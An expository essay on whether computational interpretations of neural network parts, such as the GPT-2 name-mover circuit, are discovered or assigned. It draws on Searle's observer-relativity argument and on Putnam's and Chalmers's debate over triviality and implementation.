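# Whether computational interpretations of neural network components are discovered or assigned

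## What it means to say that part of a network computes something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic units are neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training. During training, a program runs the network on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction brings the output closer to the target, so nobody chooses the weights by hand. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and reading them would tell a person almost nothing about how the network arrives at its answers.

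*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms (step-by-step procedures) that people can understand. Researchers in this field make claims such as "this neuron detects curves" or "these parts copy a name". Each claim attributes a function to a component, which may be a single neuron, a group of neurons, some larger unit, or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted mix of neurons). A computational interpretation is a claim that a component carries out a step of a stated algorithm or holds the value of one of the algorithm's variables. Whether such claims describe facts about the network is disputed. The philosopher John Searle held that nothing computes except relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. On that view, researchers would be assigning these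 interpretations rather than discovering them.

### The heads that move a name

A much-studied claim of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and finding it is called indirect object identification. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called its logit. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

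GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a running list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, with the weights summing to one. It then transforms the activations at those positions, combines them according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. A head "attends to" Mary when it gives Mary's position a large weight. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

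Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names so far, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They matched this algorithm to a circuit, a sub-network responsible for a particular behaviour, of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to John. The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

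The evidence came mostly from interventions, which set some part of a network to a chosen value and let the rest run as usual. In one kind, the knockout, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. In another, which they called path patching, they gave a head the value it would have had on a different sentence and let the change travel only along selected routes. They applied path patching to the direct route from each head to the output and found three heads that strongly favoured the right name. The label "Name Mover" summarises two results about these heads. On average, they gave the indirect object 0.59 of their attention. When the researchers simulated what each head would write if it attended only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20%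 for an average head.

The account also made a prediction. If the model works by removing repeated names, a passage that repeats both names should spoil its answer. Wang and colleagues slipped an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. On passages of this type the wrong name scored higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. (They conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.)

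Other results fit less well. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads kept 87% of the gap between the two names' logits, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Knocking out all the Name Movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Two further heads lower the right name's logit, which no step of the three-step algorithm does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the circuit on the rare sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on only about 15% of these, compared with over 99% of the sentences that the model got right. Restoring 63 of the omitted pairings of a head with a token position raised agreement on the errors to 75% and barely reduced agreement on the rest. These measurements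 showed that the original circuit left out part of what decides the model's answer.

### Four descriptions of one machine

The list of 26 heads is one result, and the story about what they do is another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as separate phases of the work, finding the responsible part of the network and then interpreting it. To see what the interpreting adds, it helps to set out four ways of describing GPT-2 small as it completes the sentence about Mary:

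- The physics: charges move through the transistors of a chip.
- The arithmetic: a head multiplies activations by its weights and adds the product to the residual stream.
- The algorithm: a variable holds one of the names in the sentence, and a step copies its value to the output.
- What the variables stand for: the value is the name of the person who receives the drink, or perhaps just a word that has occurred once.

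Chip designers fixed the step from physics to arithmetic when they decided which voltages count as 1 and which as 0, and built hardware whose voltages follow the rules of addition and multiplication. Philosophers also argue about that step, but interpretability researchers don't have to guess at it, because the convention is documented. For a neural network, nobody specified the next step, from arithmetic to algorithm. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrasted this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into the binary file that the machine runs. With a neural network, "there was never anything like source code in the middle", because training goes straight from a goal to a set of weights.

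In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, who helped found the field, compares his work to reverse engineering a program from its binary alone. The weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the computer's memory, and neurons or directions to the variables. He writes that a reverse engineer "must assign meaning to positions in memory". The word "assign" is harmless for an ordinary program, because a programmer already gave the variables names such as `total` or `count`. A wrong guess about a memory location is wrong because of what the programmer wrote and what the program does with that location. Nobody named the variables in a trained network, so only what the network does can make a guess about them wrong.

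Cognitive scientists' standard terms for some of these distinctions come from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those procedures. Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, which we can tell from what shoppers expect, for instance that the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Two registers can add by different procedures, and the same procedure can run on gears or on electronics. In a language model, the training objective and the weights are known, but Ku and colleagues describe the algorithmic level between them as learned rather than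 pre-defined.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call it trivial to apply Marr's levels to a trained network by treating its arithmetic as the algorithm. Without some interpretation, they say, one can only call the lists of activations the representations and the whole run from input to output the algorithm. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works. An informative description has to leave some things out and group others together, and somebody has to decide how.

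### A test for discovered and assigned

An interpretation of a network component is assigned if two analysts could agree on every possible measurement of the network and the outcome of every possible intervention, yet disagree about what the component computes without either being wrong. The facts then fit both interpretations equally well, and the analyst chooses between them. If such a disagreement is impossible, facts about the network make the interpretation true or false, and it is discovered. Both are matters of degree, and a single claim can be discovered in one respect and assigned in another.

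The test concerns all possible evidence, not just the evidence so far. In 2022, two people could reasonably have disagreed about whether the 26 heads account for the model's mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues later showed that one of them was wrong. Disagreement that an experiment can settle is ordinary scientific uncertainty. It is also easier to agree that a component matters than to agree on what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats whether a network uses some information and what computational role that information plays as separate questions, each needing its own evidence.

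An analyst's choice can enter an interpretation at four places: the mapping, the algorithm, the level of detail and the names of the variables.

A mapping is a rule that pairs states of the system with states of the algorithm. The forum post *Pondering computation in the real world* shows why the choice of mapping matters with a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the sum on two lights. One light stands for the twos and the other for the ones. Given 1 and 1, the circuit lights the first and leaves the second dark, which reads as binary 10, or two. If the labels are swapped, the same lights read 01, or one, and the circuit no longer adds, although nothing in it has changed. A commenter objects that the device adds whether or not anyone reads the lights, because its states are coupled so that the same input reliably produces the same output. That coupling does exist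 under either labelling, but it does not determine which light stands for the twos. In a network, choosing a mapping means deciding which heads, neurons or directions hold "the repeated name", and there are vastly more candidates than in the half adder.

Even when the mapping is settled, more than one algorithm may fit. Correct answers are weak evidence for any particular procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a transformer with one layer and two heads can solve a simplified version of the name task perfectly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a second description of the GPT-2 circuit using two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. It predicts the gap between the two names' logits as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal. Interventions can distinguish this weighted sum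 from the three-step algorithm, which removes the repeated name. If a researcher sets the two signals against each other, the weighted sum still gives a prediction, but the three-step algorithm does not cover the case of a partly removed name. That counts in favour of discovery, at least for this pair of descriptions.

Descriptions can also differ in their level of detail. The name task can be described as three steps, seven classes of heads, 26 separate heads, or a list of every multiplication. These descriptions can all be true, so two analysts who prefer different ones need not disagree. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews conflicting accounts of how networks add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It attributes much of the confusion to researchers who compared models without distinguishing between levels of abstraction.

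Olah says that the pictures and labels his group attaches to neurons are like variable names in a program, and that the weights are the actual code. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. But "Name Mover" identifies a head and also describes what its activity is about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it represents its content, and complain that researchers use the word "feature" for both. A name that describes a component's behaviour can be wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in another model that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. Across 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also tested groupings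 without using labels, by exchanging the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's output changed. Exchanges within the Name Mover group changed it less than exchanges between a Name Mover and a head from another class, which suggests that the group is more than a label.

### Choosing a question and choosing its answer

An interpretation is not arbitrary merely because a person made choices in reaching it. Wang and colleagues chose the task, the fifteen sentence templates and the measure of success, and they studied only the attention heads, not the other parts of each layer. Those choices determined their question but not which heads would turn out to matter, and the backup heads surprised them.

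The same is true of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the original circuit reproduces 15.2% of them when the rest of the network's activations are replaced with averages, 40.6% when they are replaced with activations from another sentence, and 10.0% when they are replaced with constants learned for the purpose. The result depends on the analyst only in that the analyst chooses which of these three questions to ask, and each question has one answer that the analyst does not choose.

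*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes a similar point about physical systems in general: a system can have many computational descriptions even though its causal organisation does not depend on an observer. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, since the level that matters depends on what researchers want to explain or control. They may well be right, but choosing a level only determines which question the researchers are asking. A harder case arises when analysts have already agreed on the task, the level of detail and what counts as a fair mapping, and two contradictory algorithms still pass every intervention test. An analyst who then picks one of the algorithms is choosing the answer to a question that was already fixed.

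## Searle's argument that computation is observer-relative

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that the analyst's choice comes in well before anyone has two algorithms to compare. He criticized the view that the brain is a digital computer, which he called cognitivism, and complained that people on both sides treated it as an ordinary empirical claim, like the claim that the heart is a pump. He concluded that no physical fact about the brain could make it a computer: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Chapter 9 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) repeats the argument with some changes.

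Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He took for granted that computers do manipulate symbols, but he withdrew that assumption ten years later. His new case contains two arguments that are easy to confuse, and he thought only one of them was deep.

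### The wall that runs WordStar

Both arguments start from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape and moves the tape one square at a time, following instructions that each give a condition and an action. Nobody who opens a real computer finds any 0s or 1s, only states that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Almost anything will do. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who assigned the two digits to 4 volts and 7 volts, and then described a gate built from cats, mice and cheese. The first argument goes roughly like this:

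1. A system runs a program if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states so that its changes of state match the program's steps.
2. The definition asks nothing else of the physics. A carburettor may be brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. A computer made of pigeons is allowed.
3. In a large enough object, so much is going on that some pattern in it matches the structure of any given program.
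4. So any large enough object runs any program.

In Searle's example, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall is also running whatever program the brain runs. The brain would then be a digital computer only in the sense in which the stomach and the state of Kansas are.

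Searle asserted the third premise without constructing the pattern, though Hilary Putnam had published a proof of a similar claim two years earlier. The first premise is easier to attack. When WordStar runs on a desktop computer, pressing K puts a K on the screen, and pressing J would have put a J there. Pairing the wall's movements with one session of typing gives no reason to think the wall would have moved differently if the typist had pressed another key.

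Searle accepted this kind of reply. In 1990 he wrote that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result, and cited unpublished work that stressed causal relations among program states and the ability to program and control the machine. By 1992 he no longer considered the problem serious, and in his book that year he added that computation requires a causal structure that supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. (David Chalmers later worked out conditions of this sort in detail.) But in the summary at the end of the same chapter, Searle still says that people can assign a computational interpretation to anything, which contradicts his concession because walls don't meet his causal condition.

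### Mass, bathtubs and symbols

The second argument does without the wall. In Searle's own summary it has roughly these steps:

1. On the textbook definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols.
2. Physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol". Every particular symbol is a physical thing, such as an ink mark or a voltage, but no physical property makes it a symbol.
3. A physical thing is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it or uses it as one.
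4. So a system computes only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols.
5. So nobody could discover, from the physics alone, that a brain or anything else is a computer.

The third step depends on the distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features, which Searle thought one of the most important in philosophy. He gave mass, gravitational attraction and being a molecule as examples of intrinsic features, which exist independently of any observer. Observer-relative features, like being a bathtub, a chair or a nice day for a picnic, exist only relative to observers or users. If everyone died, a bathtub would keep its mass but no longer be a bathtub. He added that people don't assign observer-relative features arbitrarily, since some objects are much better suited than others to being sat on or bathed in.

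Searle accepted that scientists could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as vi, a text editor. But he held that saying the brain is running vi goes beyond that discovery and requires someone to supply an interpretation. He compared this to explorers finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which don't function as chairs until someone uses them or regards them as chairs. His only exception was a person who consciously works through a calculation, because that person is actually following the rules.

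Searle rejected the idea that a computation needs no interpreter once its steps are simple enough. A machine might multiply six by eight by repeated addition, add by operating on binary numerals, and operate on numerals by writing and erasing digits. Searle argued that even the simplest of these steps involve 0s and 1s, so someone still has to count the voltages as digits. With an ordinary computer, the user does this. With a brain, he said, theorists tacitly imagine a little user inside, a mistake he called the homunculus fallacy.

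Searle concluded that cognitivism was too unclear even to be false. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he said more mildly that nobody had yet given the question a clear sense, and that he was not claiming nobody could.

Searle considered observer-relativity a deeper problem than the claim that anything can count as a computer, and said that tightening the definition of computation would not solve it. His other examples support this, since few objects can serve as bathtubs, yet being a bathtub is still observer-relative. *Searle's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, instead derives the observer-relativity of symbols from the claim that anything can count as a computer. If that were right, the causal conditions that rule out the wall would defeat both arguments.

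### Does computation need symbols?

The first premise is true of Turing's definition, but scientists also use the word "compute" where that definition fits badly. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, points to analog computers, whose representations are not symbolic, and to neural networks, whose representations need not combine the way words combine into sentences. An attention head that copies a name does not obviously write a symbol, although the chip running it processes binary digits.

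Searle expected someone to try dropping the symbols and talking only about discrete physical states and the transitions between them. He answered that a state is computational only relative to the assignment of "some computational role, function, or interpretation". But although an interpretation needs an interpreter, a role might not. If a state's role consists in which states cause it and which states it causes, then the system has states with those roles whether or not anyone assigns them, and computers are more like carburettors than he allowed. He gave no separate argument about roles of this kind, and some later accounts of computation rely on them and leave out meaning. He qualified his conclusion with "on the standard definitions of computation", and it probably holds for only some of the definitions now in use.

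Dropping symbols from the definition of computation does not automatically make computation discoverable. Shagrir drops them and still agrees with Searle that people decide to describe the brain as a computer, and he thinks any physical system can be described that way. But he disagrees that this leaves nothing to discover, because what a brain's states represent may not depend on users, as it does for a desktop computer.

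### From "not in physics" to "assigned by someone"

The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest in the argument. It moves from a claim about vocabulary, that physics does not define symbols, to a claim about what exists, that something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. In his critique *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), Ronald Endicott found three meanings of "intrinsic" in Searle's book. The word sometimes means that lower-level properties determine a property, sometimes that the property can be defined in physical terms, and sometimes just that it is real. Showing that symbols cannot be defined in physical terms does not show that they are not real.

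Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, makes a similar complaint with an example from biology. "Pump" is not a term of physics, yet whether a heart pumps blood does not depend on how anyone regards it. Searle could hardly object, because in chapter 9 he himself uses the heart as a case where there is a fact of the matter. In chapter 10, however, he says that descriptions of what an organ is for pick out the effects that interest us, and that we supply any standard of success. Perhaps his considered view was that a heart moves blood intrinsically, but that moving blood is its proper job only from our point of view. A defender of computation can likewise say that the system goes through a causally organised series of states intrinsically, and that only the idea that it got the right answer depends on us.

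White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, disputes the inference on different grounds. He accepts that one object can run different programs under different descriptions. Let *a* be a description that picks out the wall by the molecules and causal relations that match program P, and let *b* be a description that picks it out by those that match program Q. Both refer to the same wall, so *a* = *b*. "*a* implements P" follows from the description itself, but "*a* implements Q" doesn't. The truth of such statements therefore depends on how they describe the object as well as which object they are about. Philosophers call this intensionality, and White thinks it is the sound intuition behind Searle's position. But he denies that it makes any fact depend on an observer, since it occurs throughout science.

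One of White's examples is melting ice. To define entropy, a physicist first chooses some large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and groups together all the microscopic arrangements that give them the same values. A different choice gives a different grouping. Yet the increase in entropy explains why the ice melts, and the ice melts regardless of who is watching or what they know. Another example is DNA, where each group of three bases stands for an amino acid. White says that nothing about a given triple requires it to stand for the amino acid it does, so the code is as arbitrary as the choice of which voltage counts as 1, although no person chose it. A defender of Searle can reply that "code" is our word, and that the cell contains only molecules with reliable effects. That may be so, but biologists had to find out which triple goes with which amino acid, and they could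 have got it wrong.

These examples show that a description can need a chosen vocabulary and still be true independently of whoever chose it. They don't show that computational descriptions are like this, and White admits that the role of vocabulary in causal explanation is itself puzzling. In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Erden defends Searle by drawing on Kant to argue that applying any concept to an object involves observer-relativity. This defence seems to concede too much. Mass is also a concept, so the defence removes the contrast between mass and bathtubs that Searle needed, and makes computation no more observer-relative than physics.

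### Ten-dollar bills

Even if the argument succeeds and computation is observer-relative, Searle's own views imply that computational claims can be right or wrong. People often take observer-relativity to make such claims matters of opinion, but Searle separated how a fact exists from how people can know it. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes a book review in which he lists money, marriage and property as observer-relative and mountains as observer-independent, a distinction about how things exist. A piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill only because people treat such pieces of paper as money, but someone who says it is a twenty is plainly mistaken.

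Preston thinks "observer-relative" is a bad name for what Searle noticed about computers, because a computer doesn't stop computing when everyone leaves the room. In his view, its computing depends on a past decision by its designers, who consistently assigned the binary digits to two kinds of electrical state. The opposite assignment would have worked just as well, but once they had made one, there were objective answers to whether the machine was a computer and what it was computing. He compares this to a central bank issuing currency. Two countries might print identical notes, worth one dollar in the first and five pounds in the second.

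This makes Searle's conclusion much less alarming for ordinary computers, but only because somebody made the assignment. Since nobody made one for natural systems, Preston concludes that scientists who say such a system computes are extending the concept, perhaps for good reasons. He thinks they should not claim to have found the same activity that occurs in our machines.

### A network that nobody programmed

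Searle was not writing about mechanistic interpretability, so this paragraph extends his premises to a case he did not discuss. A trained network fits them awkwardly because people assigned meanings to some of its states but not to others. For GPT-2 small, chip designers decided which voltages count as which digits, the developers decided which number stands for which token, and users read a high logit for "Mary" as the answer "Mary". Training determined how the network gets from tokens to logits, and nobody assigned any activation to stand for a repeated name.

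If Searle's premises are right, no head in GPT-2 small was computing which name to copy until Wang and colleagues described some of them that way in 2022. Before that, there were only activations and patterns in them. On this view, the researchers were the first to assign that computation to the heads, and could not have discovered it.

Searle came closest to this subject in a remark about connectionist models, the neural networks of the time. He liked them because some of them show how a system might turn meaningful input into meaningful output without any rules, inferences or other meaningful steps in between. He thought it was a mistake to assume that the intermediate steps must be meaningful because the input and output are. This is good advice for interpretability researchers whether or not the rest of his argument works. For example, even if a model's input and output are both about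 Mary, it takes further evidence to show that any particular head represents Mary.

Searle also argued that a program explains a machine's behaviour only because a programmer meant the machine to run it. For example, people explain a key's effect by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs, much as they can explain why a book begins with happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. Without a programmer's intention, the program is only a pattern. People can use the pattern to predict later stages from earlier ones, but it has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, so Searle concluded that it doesn't explain how the system works. GPT-2's developers meant it to predict the next token, not to remove repeated names, so on this view the three-step algorithm would explain nothing about why the model answers "Mary".

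That last inference doesn't look right. A carburettor has no causal powers beyond those of its metal parts either, but a blocked carburettor can still explain why a car won't start. Wang and colleagues used the algorithm they attributed to the model to predict that a certain kind of passage would mislead it, and such passages did. Anyone who knows which changes to the input will alter the answer, and which won't, knows something about what causes the answer, whether or not a programmer intended the pattern.

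Searle's argument also applies less to artificial neural networks than to the brain. He objected that physics alone doesn't determine which symbols a physical state represents, but in a computer, engineers have already settled this by convention. By Preston's standard, it is an objective fact that an attention head multiplies certain numbers. The three-step algorithm is a further claim about a pattern in that arithmetic, and Searle accepted that people can discover patterns. If researchers said only that the heads' activations have the same causal structure as the algorithm, and not that the heads compute anything, he would have much less to object to, and nearly all of their experiments would matter just as much.

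The argument from symbols also applies equally to every computational interpretation, good or bad, so it can't be used to choose between them. Haklay and colleagues' measurements count against the "previous-token" label whatever the right theory of symbols is. The argument from symbols also doesn't produce rival interpretations that fit the network equally well, so it gives the analyst no alternatives to choose from. The wall argument would produce any number of them, because on its reasoning a wall that runs WordStar runs every other program too. Searle was willing to give up that argument, on the assumption that causal and counterfactual conditions could block it, but he never specified the conditions precisely enough to check.

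## Putnam's construction and the conditions that rule it out

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam tried to prove that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton. If he was right, even a rock runs every program of this kind, so saying that a system runs a particular one conveys nothing. Philosophers call this a triviality argument, and they developed many of the more precise conditions on implementation in reply to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces an even earlier triviality argument to Ian Hinckfuss.

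Most people would rather say, as Ritchie and Piccinini (2018) do at the start of *Computational implementation*, that digital computers compute, minds perhaps do, and rocks don't. A theory of implementation has to explain what computers have that rocks lack.

### The simple mapping account

The obvious theory is that a system implements a computation when its states change in step with the computation's states. *Computation in Context* (2024) puts this simple mapping account into two clauses. A physical system P implements a computation M if:

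1. there is a mapping *f* from the physical states of P to the states of M; and
2. whenever P is in a state that *f* pairs with m₁, and M's rules lead from m₁ to m₂, P goes into a state that *f* pairs with m₂.

The account is attractive because it explains implementation using structure-preserving maps, which mathematicians understand well, and because it works for many kinds of computational model. It also doesn't mention symbols, so Searle's argument about what makes something a symbol doesn't obviously apply to it. But "whenever" could cover only the times its condition is actually met, or also the times it could be met. Putnam's construction works only on a reading close to the first, which is weaker.

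He applied it to finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton has a limited number of states and a rule giving the next state for each. Putnam began with automata that take no input, so that the current state alone determines the next one. The construction goes as follows:

1. Pick a rock and a stretch of time, and divide the time into intervals. Putnam used seven one-minute intervals starting at 12:00.
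2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason was that gravity and radiation from some natural clock always reach it, and leave it slightly different from moment to moment.
3. Lump together all the total states that the rock passes through in each interval. By the previous step, these lumps don't overlap.
4. Write down the states that the automaton would go through, one for each interval.
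5. Pair each lump with the automaton's state for that interval. If several lumps go with the same state, treat them as a single physical state, "the rock is in this lump or that one".

With four intervals and two different automata, the result looks like this:

| Interval starting at | Rock | Automaton that alternates | Automaton that switches once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | r₂ | B | B |
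| 12:02 | r₃ | A | B |
| 12:03 | r₄ | B | B |

For the alternating automaton, "r₁ or r₃" counts as A and "r₂ or r₄" counts as B, so the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's rules require. For the other automaton, r₁ alone counts as A and everything later counts as B. The rock goes through the same states in both cases. The analyst observes those states first and then matches them to the automaton's history. Given enough time, the same method would work for an automaton with a million states.

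Putnam uses times to pick out physical states, but the states themselves are ordinary ones that the rock could in principle enter at any time. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, therefore says that people who object that the states change with time have misread Putnam.

Few philosophers have concluded that rocks run programs. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who responded to this kind of argument, from Jerry Fodor in 1981 to Gualtiero Piccinini in 2015. They generally accepted that the simple mapping account is too weak and tried to add conditions to it.

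### What the rock would have done

Chalmers added counterfactuals by treating an automaton's rules as descriptions of what the system *would* do if it were in a given state, however it got there. He calls these strong conditionals and compares them to laws of nature. If bodies attracted each other for only seven minutes today, because of some freak circumstance, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

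The rock fails this condition in two ways. First, the transitions it did go through depended on outside conditions, because it is an open system. It went from r₁ to r₂, but a passing cloud or a kick might have put it into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam had argued that the rock's state did determine what came next, because a mathematically omniscient being could work it out. But he allowed this being to know the outside influences during the next interval too. Chalmers replied that this is cheating, because the state at one time has to determine the next without such advance information.

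The construction also fails for transitions that never happened. Suppose that the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other. A run that starts in A never reaches them, so the construction pairs nothing in the rock with C or D. Even if the analyst assigns unused physical states to them, there is no reason to think that a rock in the state assigned to C would move to the one assigned to D. Chalmers concluded that Putnam had matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states in one run, and not the whole set of rules that defines it.

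*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* accepts that an isolated trajectory does not determine which computation a system performs. It borrows an example in which the same record of a changing voltage can be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the Fifth backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices. It argues, however, that a real computing mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

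Putnam had anticipated an objection based on counterfactuals. He replied that counterfactuals depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that this similarity is too vague to be useful. His reply may be fair to claims of the form "if the rock had not been in A, it would not have moved to B". But Chalmers's condition requires that the system move to B in all, or perhaps most, situations where it is in A, which doesn't involve similarity between worlds.

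A different objection is that things that never happen can't matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues against the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Bishop defends only the weaker result that, over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Tim Maudlin had earlier asked whether blocking a currently idle connection could change what someone is experiencing. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends on computation, but much less of one for claims about what a system computes, because these are partly claims about what it would do in other cases. For example, "This head copies the name that occurs once" is supposed to hold for sentences that nobody has typed yet.

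### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then found that his own condition was easier to meet than it looked. A system can satisfy it for any automaton without inputs if it has a clock and a dial. The clock goes reliably through a sequence of distinct states, whatever happens around it. The dial has many possible states and stays in whichever one someone sets. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Chalmers thought that most physical systems probably contain a clock, perhaps in their patterns of radioactive decay.

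Take the automaton with four states, in which A and B alternate and so do C and D. Pair the settings of the clock and the dial with its states like this:

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

Suppose that the dial is in fact at 1. The system goes through A, B, A, B, and it does so reliably because the clock is reliable. C and D never come up, but there are now physical states that correspond to them, and they behave correctly. If the dial had been at 2 and the clock at 1, the system would have been in C and would have moved on to D. An automaton with more states that this run never reaches just needs more dial positions. (The last row is a problem, since nothing yet says what follows it. Chalmers gets round this by assuming a clock that never runs out of states.)

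Putnam's result therefore still holds in a slightly weaker form, in which every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers attributed this to the simplicity of such automata, which can only follow a single path until they start repeating themselves, or a few such paths that may join up. A clock with a dial has that much structure, so describing a system as an automaton without inputs cannot distinguish a mind or a language model from a wind-up toy or a rock.

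### Inputs, and a record of them

When an automaton takes inputs, the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input, so a system can make the wrong transition. Putnam accepted that his theorem does not extend to this case. A rock has no input device, and an analyst can't count just any physical state as an input or output. He claimed instead that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior.

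This would still be a problem for anyone who looks inside networks to find out which algorithms they run. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that goes through a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam were right, the first machine would be carrying out the prime test too. More generally, if two algorithms gave the same answers, nothing inside a system would determine which one it was running.

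Strong conditionals block this claim at first. A clock goes through the same states whatever the input, but the automaton's next state depends on the input, so their states stop matching when the input changes. A small addition is again enough to satisfy the conditionals. Chalmers adds an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape recorder that is always on. The analyst can then pair each possible recording with the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and use a dial to provide counterparts for states that no sequence reaches. Every conditional now holds, because the recording always determines which state the automaton should be in.

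It follows that the machine that only outputs zero implements the prime test once it has a recorder and a dial attached. Chalmers found this "quite counterintuitive" but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this sort. The recorder can't be ruled out for making no difference to the output, because the prime-testing machine's calculation makes no difference to its output either, and that machine is supposed to be a genuine case of implementation.

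### States with separate parts

Chalmers's main proposal was to replace the ordinary finite-state automaton, whose states are labels with no internal structure, with a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Each state of a CSA has several components, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], each with its own set of possible values. The rules specify how the next value of each component depends on the current components and the input. To implement a CSA, a system must have a separate part for each component, and Chalmers requires each part to be a distinct physical region. The parts must affect one another as the rules specify for every combination of values, including those that never arise.

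A CSA with two components shows how much this adds. Let each component be 0 or 1, and let the rule be that each takes the other's current value. Someone who wants a rock to implement this might assign one component to the left half and the other to the right half, and group the states of each half after the fact. Under the rule, a left half in a "0" state must change to a "1" state if the right half is in a "1" state, and remain in a "0" state otherwise. The change must therefore occur for any combination of a "0" state of the left half with a "1" state of the right half, and nothing about a rock makes this likely.

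Putting a recorder in each half doesn't help. A recorder in the left half registers only the input and its own past, so its next state doesn't depend on the right half. The construction can succeed only if every part records the complete state of every other part. In Chalmers's calculation for three components, each part's record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. At the speed of a brain, the system would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second.

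He was not entirely happy with this, because such a system is still logically possible and he thought it should not count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition in the automaton, or requiring the recorded information to be causally relevant, but he developed neither idea.

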